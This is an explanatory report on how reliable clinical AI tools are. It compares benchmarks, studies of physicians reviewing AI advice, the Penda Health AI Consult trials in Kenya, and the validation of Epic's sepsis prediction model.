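The citations can also mislead, because a link may lead to a real paper that doesn't support the sentence beside it. A careful reader can catch that by opening the paper. But if the answer leaves out a head scan it should have included, there is no citation to check, and the answer may still look complete because every line has a source.

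If each of the six steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would work in 0.95⁶ = 74% of cases. A real system can still answer correctly when a step fails. For example, a failed search does no harm if the model can supply the fact without it, as it probably can for warfarin. Retrieval should therefore help most with recent guidelines and rarely used drugs.

### Calculators depend on what goes into them

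In *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI* (2026), Louis-Antoine Mullie, Doximity's head of medical AI, describes a more elaborate system, Doximity Ask, which searches an index of millions of publications and guidelines that the company refreshes daily. For complex cases, it breaks the problem into steps and uses medical calculators and structured drug information. Practising physicians also review some of its answers, and their edits become feedback for later ones.

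A calculator prevents arithmetic mistakes but not wrong inputs. Doctors often estimate a woman's kidney function with the formula

clearance = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

where weight is in kilograms and creatinine, a waste product in the blood, is in milligrams per decilitre. Suppose the woman weighs 60 kg and the system finds a year-old creatinine result of 1.0. The formula gives a clearance of 47 millilitres per minute. If her creatinine has since risen to 1.6, the true estimate is 29, and doctors generally avoid nitrofurantoin below 30. The calculation is correct both times, but the first result supports a drug that may not work and could harm her.

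### One question through a team of models

Doctorina, a commercial system that patients consult directly, divides its work among several agents. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) lists the OpenAI models named in Doctorina's source code. The "doctor" agent runs on o3, GPT-5 writes the final recommendation, GPT-5 mini handles translation and follow-up, and o3-mini handles references. A routing program passes the work between them.

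Using a team of models can create new ways to miss the head scan. A router could send the woman's case to an agent that specialises in infections. If that agent passes on only a summary that omits the fall, later agents will not have that information. A reviewer given a fluent draft about antibiotics may correct the dose without checking for omissions. If three models write separate plans and only one recommends the scan, the model that combines them may drop the recommendation because the other two plans don't include it.

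More parts also create more chances of a technical failure. In the test by Nkansah and colleagues, Doctorina produced a valid diagnosis in 148 of 150 consultations in one run and 145 in another. Three of the four general models completed all 150.

The rule for combining plans matters as much as the number of models. Suppose three models make independent errors, and each omits the scan 20% of the time and recommends the same harmful drug 5% of the time.

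| Rule | Plan omits the scan | Plan includes the harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Use one model | 20% | 5% |
| Keep whatever any model suggests | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Keep what at least two models suggest | 10.4% | 0.7% |

Keeping every suggestion the models make nearly eliminates omissions but almost triples harmful recommendations. Majority voting makes harmful recommendations rare but only halves omissions. To do better on both, a capable final model has to judge each suggestion on its merits.

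### Why the final reviewer matters

Wu and colleagues tested teams built from three leading models in version 3 of NOHARM. They used three arrangements:

- **Self-review:** a model revises its own plan.
- **Serial chain:** a second model revises the first one's plan.
- **Parallel ensemble:** several models write plans independently, and an integrator combines them.

Each model received everything the earlier ones had read and written, so no detail could disappear in a summary.

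Teams of models improved significantly only when the final model was strong. When the strongest of the three models went last, teams had higher F1 scores and fewer severe errors than the best model alone. The three highest-scoring teams all finished with GPT-5.5. Comparing those three teams with GPT-5.5 alone probably overstates the gain a little, because selecting the top scorers from a larger group favors teams that scored well partly by chance.

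The final model matters so much because the doctor sees only what it writes. A weak final model can delete a good suggestion from an earlier draft or leave a bad one in.

Mixing models from different developers also helps, because a reviewing model can correct a mistake only if it does not make the same one, and models from different developers have less training in common. In an early version of NOHARM, diverse teams caused less potential harm than single models. Shared errors still limit the benefit, as they did when Nananukul and Kejriwal had twelve models vote on exam questions.

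The Doctorina study gives a rough estimate of how many missed diagnoses a reviewer could correct. Five AI systems diagnosed the same 150 cases. All five named the reference diagnosis in 70 cases, and none of them named it in eight. Doctorina missed it in 27 cases, but at least one of the other four systems named it in 19 of those, so an ideal reviewer could have corrected up to 19 misses. A real reviewer would correct fewer, because it would have to recognise the right diagnosis among plausible wrong ones.

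Teams of models also take more computation and time to run. Nkansah and colleagues cite an evaluation in which clinical agent systems improved accuracy modestly but, in some settings, used more than ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long.

Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care* compared one system that handled many clinical tasks, including finding patient information, extracting data and checking doses, with a coordinated network of specialised agents. The network did better. Splitting up such work can make a busy system faster and more reliable, but the study did not test whether the agents would notice that a patient needs a scan nobody has asked about.

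### Clinical tools and general models on NOHARM

The four RAG tools in version 4 of NOHARM are AMBOSS's LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health. AMBOSS and Mullie both report that the specialised tools did better than the general models. Both have products to sell, but they are competitors and still agree on this point.

Mullie's claim about Doximity Ask is compatible with AMBOSS's claim to have come first. Mullie claims that Doximity Ask beat OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and other leading general models, but does not mention AMBOSS.

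OpenEvidence (2026) advised readers to take the benchmark "with a grain of salt" and emphasised a different result from the same project. When physicians in the randomised study could use any resource, they used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their 202 responses (about 45) and all external AI chatbots combined in 19.8% (about 40). These figures give some indication of the product's popularity but don't measure its safety.

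Systems that use retrieval do not always make fewer severe errors than general models. In an early version of the benchmark, LiSA 1.0, which uses retrieval, made severe errors about as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap general model.

Instructions can also change the result. A commercial tool comes with its developer's instructions for clinical work, whereas a general model depends on what the tester types. In the early versions, OpenAI's models tended to recommend little, and their median scores for safety and completeness were lower than those of the other models. Prompting for more recommendations helped GPT-5 but hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a single prompt for every model will suit some better than others. Part of a clinical tool's lead over a general model could therefore come from its instructions.

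Wu and colleagues also accessed the clinical tools through APIs that the companies provided, and ARISE lets developers submit APIs to its leaderboard. This makes testing consistent and avoids copying answers by hand, but outsiders can't easily confirm that the API runs the same system that doctors use.

### A contest on OpenEvidence's own questions

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 the same 620 questions, which physicians had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. For each question, a practising physician from the matching specialty compared two answers side by side. The answers had identical formatting, and the physician did not know which systems had written them.

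The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. Ties count as neither. The results for physicians who saw the text without citations were:

| System | Accuracy | Completeness | Clinical usefulness | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +30.9 | +29.6 | +38.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
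| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −3.8 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −30.2 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

OpenEvidence led on every measure, including ease of checking, but many of the differences were small. Its lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points when only "much better" counted as a win. Physicians chose the answer they preferred and did not count dangerous errors, so the result doesn't show how often any system would have harmed a patient.

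Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with OpenEvidence and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. But OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians who completed it. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. About half of those already had OpenEvidence accounts. The tool's accuracy lead was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the others, so familiarity may explain some of the lead, but not all of it.

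Answer length explains part of GPT-5.5's poor result. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Its win difference for accuracy was −23.2 when its answer was shorter and +2.1 when it was longer. OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points when it gave the shorter answer.

The study compared OpenEvidence, a specialised medical search system, with three general models that had ordinary web search and little clinical prompting. Since every system could search, the study didn't compare retrieval with no retrieval. OpenEvidence's lead could come from better sources, better instructions, a better base model or a style that doctors like.

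### How far the source of the questions decides the winner

Many of the questions suited a search tool because good sources can largely settle them. One was what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass, and another was what percentage of patients in a particular cancer trial had a certain stage of disease. The case of the woman on warfarin is different because her doctor doesn't ask about the head injury.

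Doctors also learn what each tool is good at. If they take literature questions to OpenEvidence and drafting or open-ended problems to ChatGPT, a sample of questions from either platform will favour that platform, even if nobody selects them unfairly. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

They tested it with 187 questions from OpenAI's HealthBench. OpenEvidence still won, but its lead on accuracy fell from 24.7 to 14.1 points. The margins of error are wide, so the fall could be due to chance. This is the best evidence on how the source of the questions affects the results, because the systems and the method of comparison stayed the same. It suggests that OpenEvidence would have led even without its own questions, though they may have enlarged its lead.

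Another 2026 comparison had the opposite result. According to Feng and colleagues, its questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT service, and general models did better than specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, on several measures. Nkansah and colleagues say that three general models outperformed two specialised tools on tests of medical knowledge, agreement with clinicians and real clinicians' questions.

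In both comparisons, the questions came from a platform on the winning side. The grading also differed. Feng and colleagues report that the other comparison used 12 physicians from one institution, who scored each answer separately on a four-point scale with a standard marking scheme. The physicians were not known to be matched to questions in their own specialties. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the reversal was due to the questions.

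A model's rank can depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the three models that Wu and colleagues used in their teams, but it came last of four on every measure with OpenEvidence's questions. NOHARM penalises excessive length, whereas in the OpenEvidence study most questions were short and doctors said which answer they preferred. A model that writes brief, well-chosen plans could plausibly do well on NOHARM and badly in the OpenEvidence study.

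The results also depend on the judge. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models generally chose the same best system as the physicians but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. NOHARM's AI judges have a narrower task, matching plans to actions that physicians have already rated, and they agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

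A fairer comparison would take equal numbers of questions from several platforms and have the same doctors grade all the answers. If each tool won on questions from its own users, the winner would depend on where the questions came from, but doctors could give the result much more weight if one tool won on every platform's questions.

### How much Doctorina's design adds

The Doctorina study used 150 fictional Polish cases instead of questions from the product's own users. Outside clinicians wrote the cases, based on how often each diagnosis occurs in national health data. The AI systems and eight physicians questioned a simulated patient before giving a diagnosis and a plan. Each general model received a single instruction: "Pretend you're a doctor and consult a patient."

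Physician reviewers compared each diagnosis with the reference answer and scored the treatment plans. This report converts those scores to a scale of 0 to 100. The reviewers rated some plans poor or very poor, and these ratings are the study's closest measure of unsafe advice.

| Respondent | Correct main diagnosis (%) | Treatment score | Poor or very poor treatment plans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0 | 83.7 | 7.3 |
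| Kimi K3 | 78.7 | 82.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0 | 86.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7 | 73.2 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7 | 62.9 | 20.7 |
| Physicians | 57.0 | 61.2 | 26.3 |

Doctorina had the highest rate of correct diagnoses, but its treatment plans were no better than those of Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3. A correct diagnosis also did not reliably mean good care. In 23 cases, Doctorina named the right condition but scored below "good" for its tests or treatment.

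The study needs the same caution as the OpenEvidence one. Six of its nine authors list A.I. Doctor Medical Assist, the company that makes the product, as their affiliation. The reviewers could see which system had written each answer, and they assessed Doctorina and the physicians together but the general models separately. One reviewer assessed the general models' answers in 104 of the 150 cases.

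Doctorina also ran four times, whereas each general model ran once. Nkansah and colleagues excluded two of the Doctorina runs because the development lead identified them as runs of a different software version. Of the remaining two, they used the one with fewer technical failures for the main results. In the other, Doctorina's treatment score was 8.3 points below Claude Opus 5's, a statistically significant difference, and its lead over that model in diagnosis was no longer significant.

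The simulated patient and Doctorina's doctor agent both ran on o3. Questioning a patient may be easier when the same model plays both roles. The study did not test this, but using a different model for the patient would have avoided the problem. The physicians worked without reference materials in a single session of about six hours, so the results are also a poor measure of how physicians would perform in a clinic.

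### Why finished products cannot isolate design

Suppose a clinical product makes severe errors in 5% of cases and a general model makes them in 10%. Buyers can't tell from these rates whether retrieval and the rest of the system around the product's model reduced errors. If the product uses a newer model that would have a 5% rate by itself, the surrounding system has contributed nothing. If it uses an older model that would have a 15% rate, the system has prevented two thirds of the severe errors.

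Companies usually don't disclose the information that would settle this, so outsiders rarely know which base model a product uses, what data the company trained it on, which documents it searches or what instructions it contains. Products also change without notice. Feng and colleagues could identify the OpenEvidence system they tested only by its date, because it had no version number.

Doctorina is a partial exception because its source code names the base models. Its main models, o3 and GPT-5, date from 2025, yet it came close to much newer models on treatment and did at least as well on diagnosis. This suggests that the system's design may improve its answers. But nobody ran o3 or GPT-5 alone on the same cases, so the size of any improvement is unknown. Nkansah and colleagues also have no record of exactly which components the deployed system used, and they acknowledge that their comparison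 does not separate the effect of the models from that of the system around them.

A developer could look for the source of severe errors by giving one model the same patient cases three times: without documents, with documents from the product's search engine, and with documents that specialists chose. If severe errors fell only with the specialists' documents, the search engine would be at fault. If they didn't fall even with those documents, either the model would be failing to use good evidence or the errors would have nothing to do with missing literature. Wind and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on radiology questions, keeping each model fixed while they changed the text it received.

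## Can clinicians and patients catch the errors?

A person usually reads a medical AI system's advice before anyone acts on it, and developers rely on that person to catch its mistakes. Several trials have tested how well doctors and patients do this.

### What a reviewer has to do

To stop an error, a reviewer has to notice the questionable part of the answer, doubt it enough to check, know or find out what is right, and have time to do so before acting. If a doctor managed each of these steps 80% of the time, independently of the others, they would stop only about 41% of errors (0.8⁴). In practice the steps are not independent, because a tired doctor with a full waiting room may fail at several of them at once. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research on automation bias, reporting that people most often skip checking a machine's advice when they are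 under mental strain, and that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible.

Errors of omission are especially hard to notice. If an AI system recommends the wrong antibiotic for the woman on warfarin, the doctor can see the drug's name on the screen and look it up. If the plan leaves out the head scan, the doctor can notice only by working out independently what the plan should contain, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

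The family doctor who wrote the note has an advantage in catching the error over a colleague who approves the plan after reading only a summary, because the family doctor heard about the fall from the patient.

### Why doctors with AI scored below AI alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, but this did not significantly improve their reasoning scores. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only conventional references, although the confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 30 points.

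GPT-4 is outdated, but the pattern has recurred. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI did help. In one, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores on patient-care tasks but made them slower. In the other, published in 2026, physicians diagnosed better with AI, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

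The randomised study by Wu and colleagues used a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, and real consultations. Each of the 101 physicians wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases, two under each of three conditions:

- **Conventional resources:** internet search and standard medical references, but no AI.
- **AI-assisted:** a chat window with GPT-5.4.
- **Any resource:** anything the physician liked, including commercial clinical AI tools.

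The order of the conditions varied, and the team compared each physician's own results across conditions. It scored the physicians' plans against the same specialist ratings it used for the AI systems' plans.

Physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but the gains were modest, partly because many of them hardly used it. The chat records cover only 72 of the 101 physicians, so the other 29 apparently never sent the assistant a message. Plans written with AI scored much higher than plans written without it, but that comparison is less reliable because the physicians who chose to use AI may have differed from those who didn't.

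Physicians using AI still scored below the leading models working alone. In the chat records, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians then left out of their plans. Physicians sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better.

The physicians also had good ideas that the assistant lacked. When Wu and colleagues added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to each physician's plan, the combined plans scored higher than the physicians' own plans or the assistant's answers. The physicians had left out some of the assistant's good suggestions, much as a weak final model in a team of models can delete good suggestions from an earlier draft.

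Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring. The automated judge often counted an action as omitted if the plan implied it without stating it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which doctors may do without writing them down, although the physicians were asked to write complete plans. They were also volunteers with no patient waiting for the result, so they may have been less thorough than usual.

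### What happens when the advice is wrong

Whether doctors follow advice, good or bad, seems to depend on how convincing it looks. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time.

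Citations made a large difference to how the physicians responded:

| Situation | Without a supporting citation (%) | With one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopts the model's answer | 34 | 77 |
| Physician right, model wrong: keeps own answer | 92 | 35 |

Physicians were more willing to follow advice that came with a supporting citation, but no better at telling good advice from bad. In cases where the physician and the model disagreed and one of them was right, physicians with a supporting citation ended up right 77% of the time when the model was right and 35% of the time when it was wrong. Without one, the figures were 34% and 92%. At these rates, citations would help only if the model were right in more than 57% of such disagreements. However, the physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, and those who already believed the answer may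 have been more likely to say that it did.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues that directly tested how wrong advice affects diagnosis. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the advice unchanged. The other received advice into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the cases.

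The group offered unchanged advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group offered advice with errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Half of the second group's advice was still correct, so the drop on the three altered cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the wrong advice probably did not reach everyone in the second group.

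The trial shows that trained doctors can follow bad advice, but not that they would have done better without AI, because no group worked without it. It also included no untrained doctors, so the training may have helped somewhat. A system that gives wrong advice in half of all cases is unrealistic, although doctors might be less alert to rarer errors.

Explaining the AI's advice does not necessarily protect doctors from its errors either. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the system displayed visual explanations.

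### Why patients got less from chatbots than the models could give

Patients usually know less medicine than doctors, so they have less reason to doubt a wrong answer. They also decide which symptoms to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search.

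When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models were good at naming a relevant condition (94.9% of the time) but mediocre at deciding what the patient should do (right 56.3% of the time). People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did just as well as these people at choosing a response and significantly better at naming a condition.

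Much of the information did not reach the model before it answered. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the full description, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's first message left out important details. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

The participants then struggled to tell the models' correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% of the conditions correct.

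The models themselves caused some failures. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the right advice, to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and the simulated results only weakly predicted which cases people would find hard. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on simulated patients, including the comparison of Doctorina with physicians.

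All three chatbots are now old, and newer ones may generate better follow-up questions. The participants were also acting out a description, and might describe their own symptoms more or less fully. But better medical knowledge alone would not fix the problem, because the models already contained far more of it than the participants got from them.

### How an AI safety net worked in Kenyan clinics

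Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reverses the usual roles by having AI check the clinician's work. The clinician examines the patient, makes the decisions and writes the record. AI Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o, checks the record in the background at several points, such as after the diagnosis and the prescription. A green tick means it has found no problem, a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read, and a red pop-up marks a serious concern that the clinician must acknowledge but can overrule.

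This arrangement is well suited to catching errors of omission, because the model can flag a missing test that the clinician never considered. It also doesn't depend on the clinician asking for help. An earlier version worked only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Penda randomly assigned clinicians to the two groups, and independent physicians who did not know about the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reported figures imply that treatment errors fell only from about 57% of visits to 49%.

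The tool achieved much less at first. In the first month, when staff had some initial training but little further support, they left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits. This was about the same as in the comparison group, where the tool ran but clinicians couldn't see its alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, tracked how often each clinician left red alerts unresolved, and told clinicians how they ranked. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

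The table shows how much less often clinicians with AI Consult made each type of error than those without it:

| Type of error | First month (% fewer) | With active support (% fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7 | 31.8 |
| Ordering tests | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| Treatment | 4.3 | 12.7 |

The first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance. Staff support probably explains much of the later improvement, but Penda also fixed a technical problem that had slowed the tool's responses during that month.

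Clinicians with the tool spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes for the others. They also wrote longer notes, and since the physicians rated only the records, some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it, and several authors work for OpenAI or Penda.

The physicians still found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where AI Consult's last check of the treatment was green. One infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen these alerts, because early in the study red alerts did not appear reliably.

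### Better decisions without clearly healthier patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda that measured what happened to patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

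Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no clear benefit. It had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest reduction.

The clinicians' decisions did improve. When an expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, the AI group had 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Such improvements are hard to detect in patients' health because many patients in primary care recover even after an imperfect decision.

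The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. In these visits, clinicians not acting on good advice was a more common problem than bad advice. The panel judged 91.8% of the alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

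Unlike the earlier study, this trial added no incentives to use the tool. That might have reduced the benefit, but the two studies measured different outcomes, so comparing them cannot show whether it did. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same chain of clinics, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult. That would make the groups more alike.

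### Does relying on AI weaken doctors' skills?

Doctors who rely on AI for years could lose the knowledge they need to catch its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of this. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths. The share of these colonoscopies in which 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

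That decline could matter for patients, but the study did not assign anyone at random. The mix of patients may have changed between the two periods, or the season may have affected the result.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after they used similar software. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

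| Doctors | Before (%) | With AI (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The evidence for the less experienced group is limited, because three of its seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. For the experienced doctors, the adjusted odds of finding a polyp afterwards could have been from 24% lower to 12% higher. The best estimate from Poland was 31% lower odds, so the Norwegian result is evidence against a loss that large but not against a smaller one. The studies also counted different kinds of growth.

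Neither study is strong evidence about language models, which help doctors reason rather than spot things on a video. At Penda, clinicians seemed to learn from the AI. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group that could see its alerts, and stayed at 45–50% in the other group. The clinicians who saw alerts may have become better at their work, or they may have just learned to write notes that avoided alerts. To find out which, researchers would have to test them without the tool.

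### When review reduces errors and when it adds them

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share a of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but spoils a share s of its right answers. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × a > s × (1 − a)

A doctor who improves the results of a mediocre system can make those of an excellent one worse. If the system is wrong in 25 of 100 cases and the doctor corrects 40% of those errors, review removes 10 errors. It reduces the total as long as the doctor changes fewer than 10 of the 75 right answers to wrong ones. If the system is wrong in only 3 of 100 cases, the same doctor removes 1.2 errors on average, so review helps only if the doctor changes fewer than about one in 80 right answers to wrong ones.

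That helps explain why physicians using AI scored below the best models on written cases. Physicians can also examine the patient and ask about facts that no written case includes, so their lower scores do not mean that hospitals should remove them.

Review works better when the reviewer can check the answer directly against the evidence. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, but pathologists clearly adopted its error and became less accurate in only 12. Overall, their accuracy improved with AI more often than it declined. The pathologists could look at the tissue themselves, whereas a doctor reading a treatment plan has no comparable way to see what is missing.

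The timing of the AI's suggestion may also matter. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI suggestion, but they were more likely to do so when they saw the suggestion early. This is a reason for doctors to commit to a plan before they see the AI's. The question is not settled, because the 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium* found that AI helped whether its opinion came first or second.

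Warnings can direct a reviewer's attention to doubtful advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The benefit could be smaller in practice, because other models may easily spot an error a researcher inserted but miss one they would make themselves.

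Clinicians' review of AI output is most likely to add errors when they are hurried and start from a polished answer with persuasive citations. It is more likely to reduce errors when they have time, have seen the patient and have already written a plan. Penda's arrangement is the most promising for catching omissions, because the AI checks the clinician's plan for gaps rather than the other way around. But it only works if clinicians act on the alerts, and even with coaching and tracking, they left serious alerts unresolved in a fifth of visits.

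## Do regulation and hospital governance make clinical AI more reliable?

At Penda, serious alerts went unresolved about half as often once managers coached clinicians and tracked their responses. This was small-scale governance, in which an institution sets rules for using a tool and checks whether staff follow them. Some critics of clinical AI think the industry as a whole lacks this kind of control, and that errors persist because nobody is required to look for them before release, monitor for them afterwards or withdraw a system that keeps making them. If they are right, the same model should do less harm in hospitals that test it on their own patients and switch it off when it fails.

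One of the best-documented cases is a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system is not a language model, but researchers have tested both the original version and its replacement on large numbers of real patients.

### The sepsis warning that missed two thirds of cases

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to many American hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

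In June 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published an external validation of the model covering 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. With the threshold set at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, about 12% of which involved sepsis. It caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Doctors also learned little from the model that they didn't already know, because only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly.

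The usual measure of such a model's performance is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan team measured 0.63. Epic's fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

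In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. This was a problem with the definition, not a miscalculation. The model also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could get credit for a diagnosis the doctor had made first.

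Other hospitals had similar results. Northwell Health reviewed 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools and found that the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65, according to TechTarget.

### What the second version improved

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using a single weighted formula, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it. The study also ran the old version silently on the same patients.

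The new version did better at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its correct alerts typically came before doctors first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, by 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the site.

To compare the sites fairly, Wong and colleagues set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis (%) | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis (%) |
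|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1 | 14 | 13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4 | 29 | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5 | 37 | 25 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8 | 35 | 20 |

The thresholds are a good argument for local testing. Michigan would have missed many more cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14.

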